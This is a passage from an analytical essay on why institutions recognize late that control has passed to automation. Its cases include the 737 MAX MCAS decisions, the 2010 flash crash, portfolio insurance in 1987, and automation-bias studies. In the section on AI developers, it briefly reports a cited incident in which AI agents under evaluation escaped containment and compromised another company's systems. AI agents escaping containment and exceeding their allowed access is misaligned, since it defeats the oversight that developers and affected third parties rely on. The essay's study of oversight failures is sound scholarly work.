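Vaughan argued against what scholars of corporate crime call the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers break a rule when they judge that the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. She told Columbia Magazine that she chose Challenger because it looked like a typical case of misconduct. After reading the records, she concluded that the presidential commission investigating the accident had misunderstood NASA's language, and that the managers' supposed violations had conformed to NASA's rules. She still thinks schedule pressure mattered, but mainly because it influenced what engineers and managers considered reasonable.

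To support her doubts about calculation, she also cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. But she accepts that amoral calculation occurs.

Vaughan's theory becomes harder to test when she extends it to the best-known examples of calculation. Ford's managers compared the cost of fixing the Pinto with the cost of the expected deaths, at $200,000 a life, and went ahead with production. Executives in the electrical equipment industry fixed prices although they knew it was illegal. Vaughan suggests that normalization may have influenced both groups, since they were conforming to the norms of their companies or industries. If the concept covers people who conceal an offense as well as people who submit a problem for review, we learn little about what happened in a case by applying it.

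The shuttle case suggests a stricter test for whether people normalized a danger. The official record should include the warning and the reasons for accepting it, and the warning should have reached the people entitled to object. Keeping a warning out of that record is not normalization. The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful test case because investigators found evidence of both normalization and warnings kept out of the record.

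### How MCAS gained authority

In 2011, under pressure from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to put larger engines on its 737 rather than design a new aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, explains that Boeing had to mount the engines higher and farther forward because the 737 sits low to the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In some maneuvers the nose tended to rise further, toward a stall, and the pilot's controls did not resist as smoothly as the regulations required.

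Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail, without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, the software could push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

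MCAS was originally designed to correct a problem in a particular high-speed turn. On March 30, 2016, the program's general manager and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a redesign that gave it more authority to move the stabilizer at low speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". The FAA commissioned this review from experts at the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

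Boeing assessed the hazards of MCAS during development, before increasing the system's authority. Engineers use such an assessment to determine how a function could fail, how serious the result would be, and therefore how much protection the design needs. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing did not reevaluate MCAS after the increase or analyze what effects single or multiple failures would then have. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the hazard and safety assessments did not consistently reflect changes to MCAS.

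The missing analysis was especially important because Boeing was relying on pilots as the fallback. Federal guidance assumed that a pilot would respond to such a failure within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". The House committee found this result in a Boeing requirements document dated March 30, 2016, the day the redesign was approved. Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know about the test or that the software relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

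Other people at Boeing had asked about these weaknesses. In December 2015 an authorized representative, a Boeing employee with permission to act for the FAA, asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised the danger of faulty sensor readings, but Boeing colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted it. An engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could eventually end up with the stabilizer far out of position.

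### What the FAA and pilots knew

Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS seem minor. According to an internal email of June 2013, emphasizing it as a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. Employees planned instead to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and an authorized representative agreed. Hours after the 2016 redesign was approved, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House staff could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the redesign with the request.

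Removing MCAS from the manual also affected the FAA's evaluation of pilot training. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the board responsible for that evaluation was not fully aware of MCAS, and so could not properly assess what pilots needed to learn. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported the review panel's conclusion that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators.

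Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the House committee, it said its employees had repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had called it new. The House staff accepted that Boeing had not hidden MCAS from regulators, but accused the company of playing it down. A regulator who knew about MCAS could still be unaware of how powerful it had become.

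Boeing had also promised pilots an alert that would tell them when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80 percent of the aircraft. Boeing knew this by August 2017, three months after the MAX began carrying passengers, and continued to deliver aircraft with the fault. Such an alert gives no sign that it has failed, because a working one is also silent when the sensors agree.

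### Two crashes and the record of dependence

On October 28, 2018, a newly installed sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying to Jakarta. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The plane landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches they had used. The next morning, another crew fought MCAS as it pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157.

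The earlier Lion Air flight shows that pilots could compensate for the failure if they understood it. But the chance that they would fail to compensate (*q* in the earlier notation) was much higher than Boeing had assumed. The pilots had the switches they needed, but they had no indication that MCAS was active and faced several misleading warnings at once.

The institutions put different parts of this dependence on record at different times:

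| Date | Who | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Boeing's authorized representative | A question about whether MCAS was vulnerable to one failed sensor |
| November 2018 | FAA | An emergency directive stating that one false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down commands |
| May 2019 | The FAA's acting head | An acknowledgment to Congress that MCAS should have had safety-critical status |
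| September 2019 | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Recommendations for better testing of such systems |
| October 2019 | Joint Authorities Technical Review | Findings that assessments were out of date and the FAA had inadequate awareness of MCAS |
| September 2020 | House Transportation Committee | A full account of the reliance on one sensor and the missing failure analysis |

The NTSB, the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, issued its recommendations the month before the international panel reported (Insurance Journal, 2019). The House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020) announced the preliminary findings that House staff released in March 2020.

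The directive of November 2018 was the FAA's first public record of the danger from one sensor, but it did not quite amount to recognition. It did not name MCAS, and it told crews to use an existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which means the FAA still considered pilots an adequate fallback. The FAA grounded the aircraft only on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and after authorities in China, Europe and Canada had acted. Its recognition of the danger can reasonably be dated to the acting administrator's testimony in May 2019. The MAX had entered passenger service two years earlier, and somebody at Boeing had asked the right question 17 months before that.

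### Normalization or withheld information?

The history of MCAS before the first crash matches only part of Vaughan's cycle. Engineers discussed warnings and colleagues gave reasons for dismissing them, but largely in emails. Investigators found no formal review that weighed the redesigned system's reliance on one sensor and accepted it. Boeing engineers made the software more powerful but left much of the old analysis in place, whereas NASA engineers had kept revising theirs to cover worsening damage.

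Structural secrecy explains more. Teal approved MCAS without knowing its main weaknesses, and said he had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom he supervised. At the FAA, different people handled certification and pilot training. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function, and were so fragmented that it was hard to judge whether the system complied with the rules. It also found that the process for certifying changes to an existing aircraft had been followed, but dealt poorly with the cumulative effect of many changes.

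The months between the crashes fit Vaughan's cycle better. The FAA acknowledged a danger and issued a directive, but the responsible bodies judged the remaining risk tolerable and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying. In January 2019, Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of pilot training manuals remained valid.

Neither part of Vaughan's theory explains the 2013 plan to avoid emphasizing MCAS, which looks more like calculation. The criminal case also suggests calculation. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training requirements group about MCAS. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case on conditions that included payments totaling about $2.5 billion. They also charged Forkner, alleging that he discovered in November 2016 that MCAS could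 operate at low speed and kept this from the FAA. A jury acquitted him in March 2022.

In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the deal. The department made a new agreement not to prosecute, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the department's request. Victims' families asked an appeals court to intervene. By the end of 2025, no court had convicted Boeing or any of its employees over MCAS.

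The case therefore produced an admission by the company, but no verdict on what any individual intended. Even if the allegation about November 2016 is true, it cannot explain why engineers had failed to update the hazard assessment that spring, or why Teal did not know how the system worked. Withholding best explains why the FAA's training specialists and pilots knew so little, while structural secrecy better explains the ignorance inside Boeing. The two also reinforce each other, because an official who depends on someone else's summary is easy to mislead.

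### The wider claim, and AI developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, classify the 737 MAX as a case of normalization without these qualifications. They identify four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. The last fits the MAX well, since Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. But they also write that each change to MCAS came with an assessment of acceptability. The House committee's finding that Boeing did not reevaluate the system after March 2016 is evidence against that claim for the most important change.

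Boeing's false assurance also differed from NASA's because it came largely from earlier aircraft. NASA had watched damaged boosters return safely for years, whereas the MAX had carried passengers for only 17 months before the first crash. The international panel found that Boeing had reused data and assumptions from a previous design without sufficiently checking that they still applied.

Barkett and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Nejc Sedlar and others to show that normalization is widespread. They report that the review, which covered 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, found consistent evidence of normalization in every industry. This is good evidence that researchers find the concept useful well beyond NASA. It does not show how often normalization leads to an accident, because that would require a comparison with similar organizations that had none.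 It also can't show how many organizations would not fit the concept, because the review is qualitative and covers studies that apply it.

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are now present at companies developing advanced AI. These companies compete to release models quickly, and may treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence that the next model will be safe. Safety researchers can report problems without having the authority to stop a release, and the companies largely write and enforce their own safety policies. The paper also cites OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's systems. The incident shows that containment failed, but showing normalization would also require evidence that OpenAI had seen earlier warnings of such a failure and formally accepted them.

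Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that "consistency is not proof". A company that revises its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. To distinguish the two, they propose comparing the dates and content of many revisions with outside events. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new safety findings, whereas normalization should produce looser rules after competitors' moves. Researchers could begin with policies that are already public, without waiting for an accident to make the companies' archives available.

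## Diffused responsibility and changes that no one had to report

NASA and Boeing both had people whose job was to approve changes, even if those people lacked important facts. Control can also pass to automation where nobody has that job. If thousands of firms each change how they trade, nobody has to report that the market now depends on computers, because each firm answers only for its own business. On this explanation, institutions recognize a transfer of control late because nobody's duties include noticing it.

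### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described how hard it is to hold any one official morally responsible for a decision when many have contributed to it. Two common responses are to blame whoever is at the top and to blame the whole organization, but Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He proposed asking whether each official helped cause the outcome and did so willingly. Officials can offer excuses on either point, for example that someone else would have done the same thing, or that they didn't know.

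Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, asked who should correct a badly designed organization, since the people who know about a defect may not be the people with the power to fix it. He also pointed out that finding someone responsible depends on how one describes the failure. Perhaps nobody caused an entire oil spill, but investigators may well find out who skipped a usual precaution. He criticized the commission on the September 11 attacks for phrases such as "information was not shared", which leave out who should have shared it.

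Thompson wrote mainly about blame, which comes after a failure. To explain why nobody notices a transfer before a failure, we have to add that people mostly keep track of what they expect to answer for. If many decisions combine to cause harm, and no one answers for their combined effect, no one has much reason to work out what that effect will be.

This can leave people knowing very different amounts about the danger. Sometimes nobody knows that people have come to depend on a system, because nobody has collected the facts, and better data would help. Sometimes everybody knows a part, and someone needs to put the parts together. At Boeing, the people who knew about the single sensor, the slow pilot response and the greater authority of MCAS did not do this. And sometimes one person understands the whole danger but has no duty to speak. Better data or combining what people know would not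 help much then, because someone must also have a duty to report the danger and someone else a duty to respond.

### Computers and the nearest person

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computing, using the Therac-25 as an example. She identified four barriers to accountability, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) list in reconsidering her argument for machine learning. The first is many hands, since software is usually the work of teams and companies. Developers can also excuse "bugs" as unavoidable, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies can own software without accepting liability for what it does. These excuses are also available before an accident. A developer who thinks errors are inevitable and nobody's responsibility in particular has little reason to ask who would catch one.

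Sometimes people hold an individual responsible but choose the wrong one. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

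The same arrangement exists in medicine. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022) examines who would be liable under Australian law for faulty software that advises doctors. In its hypothetical case, an engineer writes a prescribing alert using a drug database with separate lists for alpha-blockers, beta-blockers and drugs that are both. The engineer wrongly assumes that the drugs on the combined list also appear on the other two, so the software recommends a beta-blocker for a heart patient who is already taking one. The doctor prescribes it, and the patient dies of an overdose.

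Prictor concluded that a court would probably find the doctor in breach of a duty of care. The patient's estate would have a harder case against the developer, because it would first have to show that the developer owed the patient such a duty. The law expects doctors to intercept bad advice, and evidence that such software often malfunctions makes it harder for them to defend relying on it. Yet Prictor cites research in which clinicians disabled or ignored between 49 and 96 percent of alerts. Doctors who do this may be a weaker check on the software than the law expects.

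A crumple zone could delay recognition that control had shifted to automation, both before and after a failure. Before a failure, an organization may believe that naming an operator has settled who is responsible. Afterward, people may be satisfied with blaming the operator and not ask what the system depended on. Elish's argument applies best where one person works directly with the machine, which may not be the case in a financial market.

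### How market making passed to automated traders

A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell a security. It might offer to buy a share at $20.00 and sell one at $20.05, earning five cents when it does both. Someone who wants to sell quickly therefore does not have to wait for an investor who wants to buy. On the New York Stock Exchange, firms called specialists did this job. Each handled particular stocks and had a duty to keep trading in them orderly, using its own money if necessary.

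That arrangement weakened over about a decade. In 2001 US exchanges finished switching stock prices from fractions of a dollar to cents, which reduced the profit on each trade. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted rules that favored exchanges able to fill orders immediately. In 2008 the New York exchange replaced its specialists with market makers who had lighter obligations. InvestmentNews reported in *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?* that automated trading firms took a bigger role as these obligations weakened and market making became less profitable.

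SEC figures show that the New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in the stocks it listed fell from about 79 percent in January 2005 to about 25 percent in October 2009. Over the same period, the average time to fill a small order fell from about ten seconds to less than one. The SEC also cited estimates that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, typically accounted for at least half of all stock trading by then.

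Market making moved from firms with obligations to programs with few obligations, though nobody had decided that it should. Brokers sent orders where they could get a better price, exchanges relaxed their rules to keep business, and trading firms bought faster connections. Rasmussen described a similar pattern in the departments whose separate decisions led to the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. A ferry company has managers who could, in principle, see how such decisions combine, but the stock market has no management. Even if every firm had kept perfect records of its own decisions, the transfer would not have appeared in any of them.

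The SEC was the closest thing to an overseer. In January 2010 it asked the public to comment on how the market's structure was performing and on the strategies and tools of high-frequency traders. It was still considering the responses that May.

### May 6, 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructs what happened next. Much of it concerns the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 that afternoon, worry about European debt had pushed prices down, and the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

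At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in stocks it owned. It used a program set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using both manual orders and programs that took account of price and time.

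High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts at first, but these firms keep their holdings small, and at 2:41 they started selling. Soon they were trading largely with one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The selling program treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more, when the same contracts were passing back and forth. Under its 9 percent rule, 27,000 traded contracts would have it sell about 2,400 more, roughly 12 times what these firms had absorbed.

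The price of the E-mini fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes, and offers to buy it fell to about 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price began to recover.

Individual stocks had no such safeguard across all exchanges. The New York exchange slowed trading in stocks whose prices moved too fast, but sellers could send their orders to other exchanges. Many market makers had set their programs to pause when prices moved beyond certain limits, so staff could check what was happening. This was a sensible fallback for each firm, but when many paused at once, the market lost its buyers.

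Some sell orders then met *stub quotes*, offers to buy at absurd prices such as one cent. Market makers posted these to comply with rules requiring them to always quote a price, and didn't expect anyone to accept. Where the old obligation to quote survived, firms could therefore meet it without supporting the market.

More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent away from the securities' values at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory body later cancelled these trades. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, but the main indexes closed only about 3 percent lower.

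In the terms used for the Therac-25, automated selling endangered both futures and stocks, but *q*, the chance that nothing else would stop the harm, was much lower for futures. Each exchange reported that its systems had worked as designed, which may well be true, since nobody had designed the market as a whole.

### Who answered for it

The day after the final report came out, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which they said had also contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

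Thompson's advice to describe a failure more narrowly helps here. Nobody in particular caused the crash, but somebody at the fund company chose a program that ignored price, and somebody at each exchange allowed stub quotes. The CFTC and SEC staffs identified both practices, but according to a notice at the front of their report, the commissions themselves had expressed no view on its findings. The report therefore does not quite count as recognition by the responsible institutions.

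InvestmentNews reported in *Stricter rules may be needed for high-frequency traders* on a speech that SEC chair Mary Schapiro gave that September. She said that high-frequency traders had essentially replaced market makers who used to have a duty to quote continuously, and asked whether firms that "effectively act as market makers during normal times" should have any obligation in bad times. She made clear that the market depended on these firms, but left open who should be responsible for that dependence. Later rules assigned parts of that responsibility.

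### Portfolio insurance in 1987

Computerized selling had contributed to a much larger crash 23 years earlier. Pension funds and other large investors used portfolio insurance to limit their losses. Following a computer model, they sold more stock or, more often, stock index futures as prices fell. This could work well for one fund, but its sales might push prices down further and lead other insured funds to sell.

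Suppose every 1 percent fall in prices leads insured funds to sell enough to cause a further fall of *m* percent. That fall causes more selling, and the total fall is 1 + *m* + *m*² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − *m*) percent as long as *m* is below 1. The total is 1.25 percent if *m* is 0.2 and 5 percent if *m* is 0.8. The size of *m* depends on how much money all the funds have insured and how many buyers there are, so a fund that knows only its own plan can't calculate it.

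A presidential task force led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady reported on the October 1987 crash in January 1988. It estimated that investors had insured $60 billion to $90 billion of stock. Prices fell about 10 percent between October 14 and 16. Under the models, the funds should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. On Monday, October 19, they sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion more, and the Dow fell 22.6 percent. The backlog shows that people still had some control, because they could sell more slowly than the models required.

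Several people had foreseen this. In 1983 Bruce Jacobs, who worked for the insurance company Prudential, wrote in an internal memorandum that price movements would tend to snowball if many investors used portfolio insurance. He had no duty to tell the market about the danger. John Phelan, the head of the New York Stock Exchange, publicly warned of a "meltdown" before the 1987 crash, but he had no authority over the futures exchange in Chicago where insured funds did much of their selling.

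How much portfolio insurance contributed is still disputed. The economist Richard Roll found in 1988 that stock markets abroad with little computerized trading had fallen further on average than those where it was common. The old obligations also did not prevent market makers from failing that day. Some specialists sold as prices fell, and some dealers in other stocks stopped answering their telephones. If the specialists' duties had still been in force in 2010, they might have helped less than Schapiro's question suggests.

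### Treasury securities in 2014

On October 15, 2014, a similar disturbance hit the market for US Treasury securities, the government's debt. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year notes fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rose by about as much, with no news to explain it. In July 2015, the staffs of five agencies, including the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, jointly reported that they had found no single cause. Trading firms that used their own money and fast automated strategies accounted for more than half of the trading, which banks had once dominated. That morning these firms continued to trade but offered smaller quantities, while banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or withdrew offers.

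The regulators again described the dependence after the event. In February 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have made many such firms register as dealers and take on dealers' duties, but a federal judge struck it down that November.

### Why the lesson did not travel

The Brady task force had concluded that stocks, options and index futures were one market. It recommended that a single agency handle matters affecting all of them, that trading halts be coordinated, and that exchanges record the time of each trade and the customer behind it. The exchanges adopted halts in 1988, but responsibility stayed divided between the SEC and the CFTC. By 2010 a halt required the Dow to fall 10 percent, and on May 6 it fell slightly less than that.

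The record-keeping was no better. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published 12 days after the crash, reported that the agencies' trading data were neither standardized nor collected automatically. Later that month, 22 years after Brady's recommendation, the SEC proposed a consolidated record of stock trades. The final account of the disturbance, which lasted about half an hour, took almost five months.

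In June 2010, regulators introduced trading pauses for individual stocks that moved 10 percent within five minutes. The pauses did not cover Treasury securities, which had different overseers, and firms did not begin reporting Treasury trades to a central system until July 2017. Regulators had divided their duties by product, but the same trading methods spread across all the products. An official who learned from a crash in stocks could therefore have no authority to apply those lessons to government debt.

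There was also less reason to act than hindsight suggests. The falls of 2010 and 2014 reversed within minutes, and the three events differed in speed and cause. A Treasury official in 2012 could reasonably have seen the flash crash as a problem with stock exchanges.

### Do more monitors notice more?

In theory, if one person watching an automated system misses 40 percent of its failures, two who work independently will both miss only 16 percent. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues tested whether adding a second person reduces missed failures in practice.

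Researchers first measured how people working alone rely on automation. In a 1999 experiment, students performed a simulated flight task with or without a computerized aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded 59 percent of the time, while students who watched the instruments without an aid responded 97 percent of the time. In a simulator study of professional pilots published in 1998, every pilot who received a false message about an engine fire eventually shut down the engine. About two-thirds of them later remembered at least one confirming sign that had not been present.

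In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared students working alone with students in crews of two. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid did not report and to follow the aid when other instruments contradicted it. Training about automation bias made students less likely to follow the aid wrongly, but no less likely to miss events. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues then repeated the comparison with professional airline crews in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001). Two pilots did no better than one, and neither training nor on-screen reminders to verify information made a difference.

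Two people monitoring independently would both miss the same 40 percent of failures only if each missed about 63 percent. Either people relax when someone else is watching, or both members of a crew make the same mistake because they look at the same display. Dina Cymek found evidence of the first explanation in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the monitoring of an automated process checked it less than people who monitored it alone, and adding the second person brought little benefit.

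Another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, also published in 2000, is more encouraging. They told some students they would have to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors of both kinds than students who did not expect to explain themselves on those points. This fits Thompson's proposal for dealing with many hands, which is to add overseers but give each one a specific duty that does not conflict with any other.

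In all these experiments, participants already had a monitoring task and had to notice a failure within minutes. None tested whether people notice automation gradually becoming indispensable. The results support the claim that shared responsibility weakens attention, at least in small groups, but we can only guess whether it does the same among regulators and trading firms over ten years.

### Accountability or knowledge?

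Critics can object that diffused responsibility explains why nobody is held accountable for a failure better than it explains why nobody knew about the transfer of control. The SEC knew of the change in market making months before the flash crash, as its request for comments shows, and Jacobs described the danger of portfolio insurance four years before the 1987 crash. The SEC also had a duty to oversee the stock market, so it is too strong to claim that noticing such changes was nobody's duty.

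Much of this objection is right. Recognizing a dependence on automation requires naming someone to answer for it, and diffused responsibility readily explains why no one was named, even where people knew enough to begin.

But diffused responsibility can also keep people from knowing about a change. Before October 1987, nobody had to add up the sales that all the insured funds had planned. In 2010 no agency could see trading across stocks and futures as it happened, and in 2014 regulators received no regular reports of individual trades in Treasury securities. This information would have been available if someone had been required to collect it. The SEC knew that fast traders had become important, but without such data it could not easily predict what would happen if they all withdrew at once.

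Diffused responsibility explains Phelan's case less well. He understood the danger, held high office and warned the public. Divided authority explains why he could not stop the selling in Chicago, but not why the officials who could have acted were not persuaded.

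## Why control that works well goes unseen

One explanation for why institutions recognize transfers of control late is that successful control produces no evidence of itself, so nobody has a reason to examine it until it fails. On a normal day, an autopilot holds its course and a hospital computer reminds doctors about tests, whether or not anyone could take over if the system failed. Anyone who warns about automation while it is still working, as John Phelan did before the 1987 crash, therefore has to persuade people who have seen nothing go wrong.

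### Infrastructure and non-events

Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, examined a computer system meant to connect about 1,400 biologists who studied the same worm. Over three years they interviewed and observed more than 100 of them at 25 laboratories. Most said they liked the system, but most had not signed on to it, and it never became the field's main source of information. To explain why, Star and Ruhleder asked what turns a technology into infrastructure and listed eight properties. For example, people don't have to assemble infrastructure again for each task, and members of a group take it for granted. It also "becomes visible upon breakdown", as when a bridge washes out or the power fails.

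In "Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure" (1996), Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder argued that a technology becomes infrastructure when people's routines come to rely on it, so they asked when something is infrastructure rather than what infrastructure is. An operation can come to depend on automation in the same way, when the people around it change how they work.

The organizational theorist Karl Weick came to a related idea in 1987 by considering work that rarely goes wrong. His article, summarized on the US government patient safety website AHRQ PSNet (*Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, 2019), drew its examples from air traffic control and NASA. Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event" because people constantly make small adjustments to keep a process within safe limits, and nothing happens when the adjustments work. For instance, an air traffic controller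 who slows one aircraft early prevents a conflict, so there is no incident to report, and a manager looking at the day's results might conclude that the controller had little to do.

Weick's idea about skilled people and Star and Ruhleder's idea about technology both apply where people and automation work together. The software's routine successes attract no attention, and neither do the corrections people make when the software is wrong. A manager who sees only that the operation is safe can't tell how much of the safety comes from the software and how much from the people.

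Safety is usually measured by counting accidents, so an organization that has none records only zeros. This makes control that works well harder to see. *Safer Systems* traces the definition of safety as freedom from accidents back to at least 1931. It opens with an invented conversation in which an industrialist asks for fewer accidents and an academic recommends telling the staff to do nothing. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2022) argues that safety management has paid relatively little attention to how things go right, and *Sociotechnical attributes of safe and unsafe work systems* adds that researchers have studied averted accidents less than actual ones.

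### What a series of zeros is worth

Suppose a plant manager thinks there is a 50% chance that her staff can no longer take over when the automation fails. The automation fails on one day in 1,000. Every failure causes an accident if the staff can't take over, and none does if they can. The plant then runs for 300 days without an accident.

If the fallback is gone, the probability of 300 accident-free days is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.74. If it still works, the probability is 1. By Bayes' theorem, the manager should now put the chance that the fallback is gone at

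(0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43.

Most of a year without an accident has lowered her suspicion only from 50 percent to 43 percent. The result depends heavily on how often the automation fails:

| Automation fails on | Chance of 300 accident-free days with no fallback | Suspicion after those 300 days | Accident-free days needed to lower suspicion to 5% | Average wait for the first accident with no fallback |
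|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100 | 0.05 | 5% | about 290 | 100 days |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 0.74 | 43% | about 2,900 (8 years) | 1,000 days |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 0.97 | 49% | about 29,000 (81 years) | 10,000 days |

If the automation failed often, the manager would soon find out whether her staff could cope without it. With automation ten times more reliable, she would have to wait about ten times longer to find out. If it failed once in 10,000 days, the first accident due to the missing fallback would happen after 27 years on average, when few of the people who once did the job by hand would still work there.

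Better automation also makes accidents rarer. If each accident did the same harm, a plant with excellent automation and no fallback could be safer than one with poor automation and a fairly good fallback. The delay matters most if the organization takes the accident-free years as evidence that the fallback works, and so cuts staff or gives the automation larger jobs. The eventual accident could then be worse than an earlier one would have been.

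Partial loss of a fallback is even harder to detect from accident counts, and in practice it is more likely than the total loss in this simplified example. If the staff would still catch half the failures, the chance of 300 accident-free days at one failure in 1,000 days rises to 0.86. The manager's suspicion that the fallback had weakened this much would then fall only to 46 percent.

She could learn much more by recording every time the automation failed and a person caught the failure. In the simple example, a single successful rescue would prove that the fallback still existed. If the record showed that the automation had never failed in those 300 days, her suspicion should return to 50 percent, because nothing had tested the fallback. In a less extreme example, the plant has either a staff that catches 99 percent of failures or one that catches half, and she initially thinks the two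 are equally likely. Ten successful rescues in a row would reduce the probability that the plant has the weaker staff to about one in a thousand.

Organizations often have evidence of successful rescues but do not recognize it. The Therac-20's blown fuses were successful rescues, but staff considered them a nuisance. The maintenance log for the Lion Air flight before the first 737 MAX crash did not mention how the crew had saved the aircraft. In accident statistics, that flight would look like any other safe flight, although it was the best available evidence that the aircraft needed rescuing.

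Records of rescues can mislead, because people sometimes override automation that was right, and counting those cases as rescues would make the fallback look better than it is. Excellent automation also gives people few chances to rescue anything. If it fails on one day in 10,000, there is only a 3 percent chance of a failure in 300 days. To learn how well the fallback works, someone would then have to disconnect the automation on purpose or combine records from many sites. A hundred plants whose automation each failed on one day in 1,000 would together have a failure about every ten days.

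Another approach is to look for smaller signs. In an interview with Diane Coutu of Harvard Business Review, Weick described operators in nuclear control rooms who note when an automatic system does not respond as expected or readings look unusual. Complete failures are extremely rare in nuclear plants, and he thought a preoccupation with failure kept these operators alert. So people can examine control that works well, but they must decide to do so without an accident to prompt them.

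### Four failures at a Boston hospital

The calculation assumed that a failure with no fallback leads to an accident that everybody notices. Software that only reminds people to do something can fail for years with no obvious accident. Clinical decision support, for example, is software that prompts doctors about tests, drugs and risks while they use a patient's electronic record. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults in these alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

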